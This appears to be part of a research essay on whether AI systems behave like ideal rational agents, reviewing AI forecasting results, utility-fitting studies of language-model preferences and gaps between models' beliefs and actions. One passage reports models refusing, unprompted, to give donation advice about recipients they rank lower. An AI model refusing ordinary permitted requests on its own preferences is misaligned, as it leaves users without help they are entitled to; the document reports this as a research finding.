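| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots showed no clear improvement relative to the professionals until 2026, when they almost caught up. The 2026 result covers only 99 questions, and nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

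On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a four-month forecasting tournament open to humans and bots. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup doesn't test forecasts over several years.

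The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's test of AI forecasters, and superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records. Several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of the superforecasters, and the best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets.

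Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with predictions the superforecasters made two years ago, in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute mentions the same problem. Because the two groups answered different questions, the Institute has to make a statistical adjustment to compare them.

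ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than they would have by copying this price. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so the best forecasters do seem to improve on the price, but much of what looks like accurate belief on these questions comes from the market.

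### Can people predict which way the errors go?

A system could match the best humans and still not be epistemically efficient, since efficiency requires that people can't predict the direction of its errors. Let A be the AI's forecast, H a human's forecast for the same question, and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. By algebra,

Average of (A − H)(A − Y) = ½ × [average of (A − H)² + Brier score of A − Brier score of H]

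If the AI and the human are equally accurate but sometimes disagree, the right-hand side is positive, so the AI's forecasts tend to err in the direction away from the human's. For example, if their forecasts always differ by 20 percentage points, the AI's is on average 10 points too far from the human's. When the AI forecasts 70% and the human forecasts 50%, an observer should expect closer to 60%.

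If the AI and the human disagree by 20 percentage points, the AI's Brier score would have to be at least 0.04 (0.2²) lower than the human's for the human's forecast to be useless in predicting the AI's errors. That is a very large lead, given that market prices on ForecastBench score only about 0.08. If they disagreed by only 5 points, a lead of 0.0025 would be enough.

The same formula applies if H is a market price. An AI system that does no better than the price it was shown makes errors that anyone who sees the price can predict. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to reproduce any reasoning that would reveal its errors, but many of the systems on ForecastBench were shown the price and still didn't use it well enough to avoid such errors.

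*OptimismBench* (2026) also finds a directional bias in the probabilities of all 16 models it tests, with some model families too optimistic and others too pessimistic. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a forecaster that tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions about economic data. In both cases, someone who knows the system's record can predict the direction of its errors better than chance.

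These patterns can differ between systems, so a correction that helps one forecaster can make another less accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose forecasts were too close to 50%, so pushing them toward 0 or 100% made them more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues tried a similar correction on their GPT-5.1 forecaster, its Brier score got 1.7% worse.

Forecasts about AI itself may be an exception. Astral Codex Ten reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous math problems with million-dollar prizes) that year. Someone who had noticed the pattern could have predicted that their next forecasts would also be too low. But some experts expect the pattern to end. They treat these underestimates as a single mistake because AI's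 abilities tend to improve together.

No one seems to have published a direct test of the systems that won in 2026, in which people guess in advance whether each forecast is too high or too low. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in fall 2026. If the superforecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions, the formula above will show whether the superforecasters' predictions still predict the direction of the AI systems' errors.

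## Do preferences become more consistent, and do they predict new choices?

Researchers can check whether a language model's choices are consistent with each other, and whether some of them predict the rest. They can't score preferences against what happens, as they can with forecasts, because there is no right answer to whether a model should prefer a kayak to a horse.

### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

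In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Models don't always answer the same way twice, so the researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

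They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average each time the chooser considers it. If outcome x has average utility μx and variance σx², then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The function Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability using the bell curve. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

Suppose a model picks a kayak over $10 in 84% of attempts, and a horse over the kayak in 69%. If every variance is 0.5, the denominator is 1, so the kayak is 1 unit above the $10 and the horse is 0.5 units above the kayak. The horse is therefore 1.5 units above the $10, and the model should pick the horse over the $10 in 93% of attempts. Holding out that pair tests this prediction. If the model usually picks the $10, no set of average utilities can fit all three pairs.

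The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs for which the utilities fitted so far gave no clear prediction. The fitted utilities predicted choices on held-out pairs more accurately for more capable models, with capability measured by score on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

The most capable models also had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. A model that answered by tossing a coin would have circular preferences 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular.

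But cycles can also become rarer because a model is more decisive, even if its ranking is no better ordered. In the example, if we took one answer for each pair, noise would make the three answers form a cycle about 8% of the time, although the average utilities never change. If the gaps between those utilities were twice as large, this would happen only 0.5% of the time, with the same ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were also more decisive, which by itself would reduce cycles. A decisive model is easier to predict, whether or not its ranking is better ordered.

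Expected-utility theory requires a consistent ranking, and it also predicts a model's utility for a gamble from its utilities for the possible outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that the average error in this prediction shrank as models became more capable, including when models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by the chances the models gave them.

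### Choices that models have to carry out

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models do the tasks they chose, because people's stated choices often differ from the ones they make when they have to live with the result. In one experiment, a model chose one of two questions and then answered it. Most of the questions were real ones from Quora. In another experiment, the model chose between two assignments from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional tasks, and started work on the one it chose.

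More capable models had fewer preference cycles. On the questions, cycles correlated at −0.67 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score, and at −0.64 to −0.82 with six other measures of capability.

This trend may come partly from weaker models choosing options by their position. If Llama 3.3 70B liked two work assignments equally, the odds of it picking the first one listed would be 257 to 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they would be about 1.1 to 1. The researchers randomized the order of the options, so a model that always picks the first is choosing between assignments at random. We would expect its choices among any three assignments to form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) 25% of the time.

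When Wang and colleagues removed the models with strong position biases, the correlation on the questions weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, and a correlation of that size could be due to chance. On the work assignments, the correlation was −0.25 among 13 models, too weak to distinguish from zero.

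Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative, because choices that go in circles are incoherent whether or not position bias causes them. They're right about coherence. But a forecaster who sees the order of the options can predict a position-biased model's choices very well, just as in the earlier example of the buyer that takes whichever supplier comes first. The researchers' own fitted model makes this correction. It gives the probability of choosing option i, shown first, over option j as

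P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ + α)))

where u is utility and α is the advantage of coming first. After this correction, more capable models still had stronger preferences, with correlations of 0.51 on the questions and 0.55 on the work assignments. The researchers didn't score the fitted utilities on held-out choices, so these results show that the models are more decisive but not how well a forecaster could predict them.

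### Making one outcome better

A model could rank 500 outcomes without cycles and still respond strangely when one of them changes slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used an AI model to write seven versions of each. The versions of an outcome differ in only one respect and are ordered from worst to best. For example, a generator might range from barely working to excellent.

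They then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, asking about each pair 20 times. If a model picks the fourth-best generator over a kayak half the time, it should pick the third-best over the same kayak at least half the time. A model passes the test for a given outcome and alternative if it never chooses the outcome less often as the outcome improves.

| Model | Passed with reasoning off | Passed with reasoning on |
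|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Consistency didn't rise steadily with size. With reasoning on, the smallest GPT-5.4 model was about as consistent as the largest, and Mini was more consistent than both. Reasoning made all three considerably more consistent but made GLM-4.5-Hybrid less so. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that Mini does well because it was distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger model, but they didn't test this.

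The test is strict because one dip in six steps is enough to fail. If dips were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5.4's score of 58.6% would mean a dip at about 8.5% of steps, and Mini's 74.3% a dip at about 5%. Even a fall from 75% to 70% counts as a failure, though the model still usually picks the outcome.

GPT-5.4 could usually tell neighboring versions apart, though Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may be unable to distinguish some of them. When it compared two versions of the same outcome directly, with reasoning on, it picked the better one 99.4% of the time. Even if all its mistakes were between neighboring versions, it got about 98% of those comparisons right. So GPT-5.4 can tell which generator is better, but it sometimes chooses the worse generator over the kayak more often than it chooses the better one over the kayak.

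The test is lenient in one respect. A model passes even if improvements never affect its choices, because its rate of choosing the outcome never falls. Opus 4.6's choices changed little as the outcomes improved. With reasoning on, it showed a clear upward trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any model, so its top score doesn't mean it responded best to improvements. But it can be reasonable for an improvement not to change a choice. For example, a generator doesn't outweigh a child's life, however good it is.

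Ajayi and colleagues also tested how well they could predict the models' choices. They fitted a formula to 80% of the pairs, assuming that each improvement raises an outcome's appeal by the same amount, and used it to predict the rest. In about 92% of comparisons on average, the formula gave the outcome a higher probability in a held-out trial where the model chose it than in one where the model chose the alternative. When the researchers shuffled the seven versions, this fell to 66%. It stayed above 50% because some alternatives are easier to beat than others.

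Most of the models' choices are therefore predictable, even though the models often fail the strict test. These results are compatible with the low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues reported, because three outcomes picked at random from a varied list will often differ greatly in value, whereas neighboring versions of one outcome are similar in value.

### A third option that shouldn't matter

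If an agent has fixed utilities, its choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third that is worse than both. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this by asking 12 models to choose between investments without reasoning first. Each investment had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures its risk. The researchers assumed that a model values an investment at

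V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. One of their prompts offers a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. If β is 1, the first investment is worth 0.05 − 0.0125 = 0.0375 and the second is worth 0.12 − 0.0544 = 0.0656, so the model takes the second. If β is 2, the values are 0.025 and 0.011, and it takes the first. Once we know β, we can predict the model's choice between any two such investments.

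All 12 models were averse to risk, to different degrees. Their rankings of investments were almost perfectly transitive, and they nearly always favored an investment with a higher return and lower risk. But the value a model placed on an investment could change with the investment's position in the list. Adding a third investment worse than both others could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

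According to Buchanan and Foster, the models' rankings are fairly stable, except when two options are almost equally attractive. Suppose adding a third investment cuts the odds of choosing A over B by 30%. A model that previously chose A 95% of the time will now choose it 93% of the time, and a forecaster can ignore the difference. But if the model previously chose A only 55% of the time, it will now choose it 46% of the time, so the best forecast changes to B.

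Buchanan and Foster also show why researchers have to compare answers to different prompts. A language model gives every possible next token a score s, and chooses token i with probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. This is mathematically the same as a chooser whose utilities are the scores plus random noise. Within a single prompt, any model's choices therefore fit a utility function trivially, so the fit is informative only if the same utilities also work for other prompts.

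### Could the questions create the consistency?

Models might appear consistent only because researchers ask their questions the same way each time. Mazeika and colleagues checked this by translating their questions, adding typos, rephrasing them, relabeling the options and placing them after long passages of code. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But they tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so we can't tell whether robustness grows with capability. Utilities for a varied list of outcomes can also be highly correlated even if many choices between outcomes with similar utilities flip.

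The order of the options is a harder problem. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. With $10,000 on offer it took the money in either order, and with $1,000 it took the car in either order. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o picks the first option when it is indifferent but has to choose. Counting order-dependent choices as 50–50 also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices for a wide range of models.

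The car example shows that GPT-4o's preferences matter when the stakes differ enough, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000. If it were exactly indifferent, it should take the money at $3,100. If it still picked whichever option came first, it might have a preferential gap, like Thornley's agent with the egg and the album, or its position bias might be strong enough to outweigh $100. Raising the offer straight to $10,000 doesn't distinguish these explanations from indifference.

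Forced choices also hide gaps in a model's preferences, because a model with no preference still has to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but their question format guarantees an answer. The models in Wang and colleagues' study face more realistic consequences but still have to pick one of two tasks. Researchers could add "no preference" as a third answer and test whether a model still chooses it after one option improves slightly.

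A model may also give consistent answers because it has learned which outcomes people usually consider good. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suspect that similar training data is the cause. The utilities could still help predict choices, since as-if rationality doesn't require preferences to have a particular source. But a simple alternative is to predict that a new model will choose what other models chose. In Wang and colleagues' study, the typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for types of question and 0.53 for sectors of work.

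### Expected utility against theories of human choice

The best-known rival to expected-utility theory is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, care more about losses than equal gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

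The Allais gambles show how the two theories can disagree. In Choice 1, option A was a certain $1 million and option B was a 90% chance of $5 million. In Choice 2, option A was a 10% chance of $1 million and option B was a 9% chance of $5 million. Suppose $1 million has a value of 1 and $5 million has a value of 1.2. Suppose also that, under prospect theory, the chooser treats a 90% chance as if it were 71%, a 10% chance as 19% and a 9% chance as 18%.

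| | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Prospect-theory value of A | Prospect-theory value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Choice 2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

With these values, expected-utility theory predicts B both times, while prospect theory predicts A and then B. The second pattern is common in people, and no utility function can produce it.

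To compare expected-utility theory and prospect theory fairly, researchers would have to test both on gambles that weren't used to fit them, because prospect theory has more adjustable parameters. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models value gambles more nearly as expected-utility theory requires, but prospect theory's predictions might have improved too. Buchanan and Foster's estimates of β assume expected utility, so they can't show which theory predicts better.

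Mazeika and colleagues compare rival theories of how models value delayed rewards. Economists' standard model of a rational agent uses exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same percentage of its value with each month of delay. People's choices usually fit hyperbolic discounting better. A simple version values a reward n months away at 1/(1 + kn) of its full amount, where a higher k means steeper discounting, so each extra month takes off a smaller percentage when the reward is already distant.

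If k is 0.1 per month, someone who discounts hyperbolically takes $1,000 now over $1,150 in two months, because the later sum is worth only $958 to them. But they prefer $1,150 in 26 months to $1,000 in 24 months, because those sums are worth $319 and $294 to them now. If they could choose again after 24 months, they would switch to the $1,000, while an exponential discounter would not change their choice.

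The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later. Hyperbolic discounting fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and exponential discounting fitted them poorly. Across models, hyperbolic discounting became more accurate as capability rose, while exponential discounting became less accurate.

In this case, the standard rational model did worse as capability grew, and a formula that describes people did better. The evidence is limited because the researchers left out models whose choices didn't produce a consistent curve, and they compared how closely the formulas fitted the choices rather than how well they predicted new ones. Each model also made all its choices at a single time, so the researchers couldn't see whether it would later change its mind. A rational agent unsure how risky it is to wait might also produce a similar curve.

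### Predicting choices in another setting

Most of these tests predict answers to more questions of the same kind, but a forecaster usually wants to know what a system will do in other kinds of situations.

Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing this. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest utility in the forced choices. The share of matches rose with capability and exceeded 60% in the largest models. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but the models were only stating preferences.

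The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the forced choices of a simulated assembly of US citizens. The share of its open-ended answers that had the highest utility was 36.6% before training and 30.0% afterwards. They take this as evidence that the model still mostly used its utilities when answering open-ended questions. But utility maximization does not explain most of its answers, either before or after training.

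Wang and colleagues found that models' free writing predicted which questions they chose to answer, but poorly predicted what they did with tools. The researchers let models write about anything they liked, then composed 20 questions that would elicit similar writing. When the models chose which questions to answer, nearly all of them preferred these 20 to every category of question from real people. An AI annotator labeled 84% of the free essays "contemplative", but when given a computer and free time, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

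A more decisive test would fit utilities in one setting and use them to predict choices in another, across models of widely different capability. Researchers could ask each model to choose between pairs of 100 tasks, fit its utilities, and publish predictions of which tasks it will choose in a real workload. They could then give the model ten of those tasks with time for only three, and vary the order and wording of the list. This would not test whether the model also works harder on the tasks it ranks highly.

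The utilities' predictions would have to be compared with simpler forecasts, such as that the model takes the first three tasks, makes the same choices as other models, or chooses as people would. If the utilities outperformed the best of these forecasts by a wider margin as capability grew, that would be strong evidence that idealized models predict preferences better as systems improve. If the utilities predicted new pairs almost perfectly but the workload no better than the simpler forecasts, their accuracy on the forced choices would be little evidence of how the system behaves elsewhere.

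## Can a system be right about the world and still act inconsistently?

An agent that can't foresee what its actions will do can't reliably choose the best action, so we might expect a system's choices to improve along with its beliefs. Developers also train language models for both, first to predict text and then to complete tasks. If beliefs and choices do improve together, evidence that a system's beliefs are close to ideal would help us predict what it will do.

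Developers can correct a system's beliefs more easily than its preferences. Every prediction in pretraining has one right answer, and so does a question about a date. But there is no correct amount of risk to take, so a choice between a certain $500 and an even chance of $1,000 has no right answer.

Small errors also build up over a series of actions. Suppose a system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error spoils the result. It will complete 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and less than 1% of 500-step tasks, yet it would look nearly perfect if tested one step at a time. Real systems can often notice and fix errors, so they may do much better. Still, the transformers that Hägele and colleagues trained to imitate an optimizer learned what to aim for faster than they learned to take many accurate steps in a row.

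### Rational beliefs and human-like preferences

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 16 questions that psychologists designed to reveal human biases. Ten questions test beliefs, such as whether the model takes account of how common a condition is. Six test preferences, such as whether it avoids gambles with unknown odds. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and include a large recent model, a smaller one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers asked each question 100 times and classified the answers as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people's answers are) or neither.

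One preference question gives the model $1,000, then offers either another $500 for certain or a 50% chance of another $1,000. A second question gives it $2,000, then offers either a certain loss of $500 or a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, the model can end up with $1,500 for certain or with an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first case and gamble in the second, which no utility function over final wealth allows. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 attempts, while Llama 3 70B always took the certain option.

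The table counts the questions on which each large model gave one kind of answer significantly more than half the time.

| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

The gap between beliefs and preferences was wider in more advanced models. The large recent models gave rational answers 41 percentage points more often than the older models on questions about beliefs, but 23 points less often on questions about preferences. They also gave rational answers 24 points more often than the smaller recent models on beliefs, but 33 points less often on preferences. Human-like answers about preferences were 22 points more common in larger models, but this difference could be due to chance.

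Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback teaches models to choose as people do, while more data and computation help them find the correct answers to statistical questions. They didn't test either idea.

Six questions are too few to establish a general trend in preferences. The scoring is also stricter than expected-utility theory. A model that gambles in both versions of the $1,500 question counts as neither rational nor human-like, even though a risk-seeking agent could consistently make those choices.

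Later evidence on preferences is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models came closer to valuing gambles as expected-utility theory requires, but discounted delayed rewards in a more human-like way. In the newer models Kraishan tested, framing shifted choices in the opposite direction from how it shifts people's choices. The trend in beliefs has more support, since Jhang found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 handled base rates almost perfectly.

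The belief results have an exception. In another experiment, Bini and colleagues showed models a chart of a series in which each value was a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a random shock. If ρ is 0.5 and the latest value is 40, the best forecast is 20 for the next value and about 1 for the value five steps ahead. The large models' forecasts were close to ideal for the next value, but five steps ahead they overestimated how long the effect of a high or low value would last, as people do.

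### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Even if a model's preferences are consistent, they may not affect how it behaves. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes from the same category (religions, animals, countries or policies). The outcomes included saving 60 giant pandas and funding a particular policy. Zhou and Ackerman then fitted utilities to these choices using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and category.

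The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for, and a majority vote decided which was better.

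If the models' preferences motivated them, the work they did for preferred outcomes should usually have won. Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, it won 51.2% of the time. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the quality of the work could be changed at all.

| First piece | Second piece | First piece's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a preferred outcome | For a less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
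| With a request for effort | Without one | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| For a harmful cause | For no stated cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Asking the models for effort clearly improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so they had room to improve. A preferred outcome didn't clearly improve the work in any of them. Larger differences in utility didn't help either, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

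Some of the improvement from asking for effort may just reflect longer output. The request made reports on technical failures about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer pieces. But a separate AI model that didn't know which prompt had produced each piece also rated the essays' arguments as deeper and the translations as more fluent.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. Their result is strong evidence against promised outcomes having a large effect on writing quality in these models, though the true win rate could be as high as about 54%. But the models might have assumed that the sponsor was fictional, in which case even an ideal agent would have no reason to try harder. Harmful causes did lower the quality of the work, so the models weren't ignoring the promised outcomes altogether, although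 training to avoid harmful requests could produce that effect even if the models didn't believe the sponsor was real.

A defender of expected utility could also argue that the models' main goal was to do what the user asked. A model with that goal would do equally good work for both outcomes and better work when asked for effort, as these models did. So the experiment is evidence against using utilities from forced choices to predict writing quality, but not against every expected-utility model. The forecaster would still have to identify the right goal before seeing the results, and the 94.4% accuracy on held-out choices doesn't help with that.

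The study left out the most advanced models because of the cost, and it measured only how well the models wrote. Preferences might still affect which tasks a model accepts or what it recommends.

### Where preferences do predict behavior

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) ranked 72 possible donation recipients by how much each of five leading models preferred them. In separate conversations, they asked each model which of two recipients a user should donate to. The ranking implied by this advice almost matched the preference ranking, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

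The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they preferred less. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.83, and nobody had told the models to act on their preferences.

The donation question is so close to the preference question that we would expect similar answers. The refusals are more informative, because the researchers hadn't offered refusal as an option. But the models' low rankings of some groups may not cause the refusals. Training models to be cautious about controversial groups could make them both rank those groups lower and refuse to discuss them.

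The effect on performance was much weaker. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, but by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. The researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance on complex tasks that required a series of actions.

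These results fit Zhou and Ackerman's, but they don't rule out effects on other kinds of effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who will receive it. Persistence may be a better measure of motivation than writing quality, since a model that gives up early has plainly done less work.

Models' answers to questionnaires can also reflect different preferences than their choices in games do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in questionnaires than in games. A forecaster who relied on the questionnaires would overestimate how generous the models were in the games.

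### Knowing the best action and taking another

A model can also work out which action is best and then take a different one. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened in a simple game. The player has 50 turns to press buttons that give random rewards, with a different average for each button. To do well, the player has to try enough buttons to find a good one, then press it often.

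A standard strategy, called upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest score. In a common version,

Score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of turns so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. Suppose that after 20 turns, one button has averaged 0.6 over ten presses and another has averaged 0.3 over two. Their scores are about 1.4 and 2.0, so the player should press the second button, because its true average is much less certain. A button that the player has never pressed comes before both.

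The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It made the greedy choice, the best button it had already tried, 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction).

An expected-utility model would predict Gemma2's calculations well but its button presses poorly. The rule "it presses the best button it has already tried" would be right far more often. This rule also fits larger models better than smaller ones. The smallest Gemma2, with 2 billion parameters, mostly copied whichever button appeared most often in its prompt, choosing it up to 96% of the time. At 27 billion parameters, the figure was only 14%, but the model still tended to press the best button it had already tried.

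Bini and colleagues found a similar gap between what models know and what they choose. They gave models a summary of prospect theory's main findings about human mistakes and told them to avoid those mistakes. On three questions about gambles, the models gave rational answers about 29 percentage points less often than when the prompt only told them to think like a rational investor. A step-by-step guide to calculating expected utility didn't help either. Both results are evidence against the self-correction proof's premise that an AI will correct any bias it knows about, at least for these older models.

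The gap may not be permanent. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller Gemma2 models with rewards for doing well in the game, and both made better choices. The smallest model also tried more of the buttons. Gemma2 27B played almost as well as the standard strategy once it had tried every button, so a large part of its trouble came from exploring too little.

These models are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current agents fail to act on what they know. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents still vary from one run to the next, but an agent that fails on some runs may not have known the right action then. Researchers could measure the gap between knowing and acting in a long task by pausing an agent before each important step, asking a copy which action is best, and comparing the answer with what the agent does next.

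### Forecasting beliefs and actions separately

If a system's beliefs are nearly ideal but its actions aren't, forecasters should use different models to predict its beliefs and its actions. The ideal model is better for predicting what the system will say is true, provided the system has a good record on similar questions. To predict what the system will do, forecasters should fit a model to its past actions or use what they know about its training.

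In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues describe a method for separating a model's beliefs from how it acts on them. They ask the model for its probabilities and its decision, then find the costs that would best explain the decision given those probabilities.

For example, suppose an AI system decides whether to stop a machine for inspection. It stops the machine when it thinks the chance of a breakdown is 20%, but not when it thinks the chance is 10%. If it is minimizing expected cost, it must be treating a breakdown as between 5 and 10 times as costly as an inspection, so it should also stop the machine when it thinks the chance is 30%.

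Suppose the system has accurately estimated the chance of a fault, but has stopped the machine for inspection in only 60 of the last 100 cases where its estimate was 30%. A forecaster can use the ideal model to predict that the system will raise its estimate after a bad sensor reading. But if the new estimate is 30%, she should give only a 60% chance that the system will stop the machine. If most of the missed inspections came late in long shifts, she should give a higher chance early in a shift and a lower one near the end. If the developers then train the system on whole shifts and it inspects the machine in 98 of 100 such cases, she can use the ideal model to predict its actions too.
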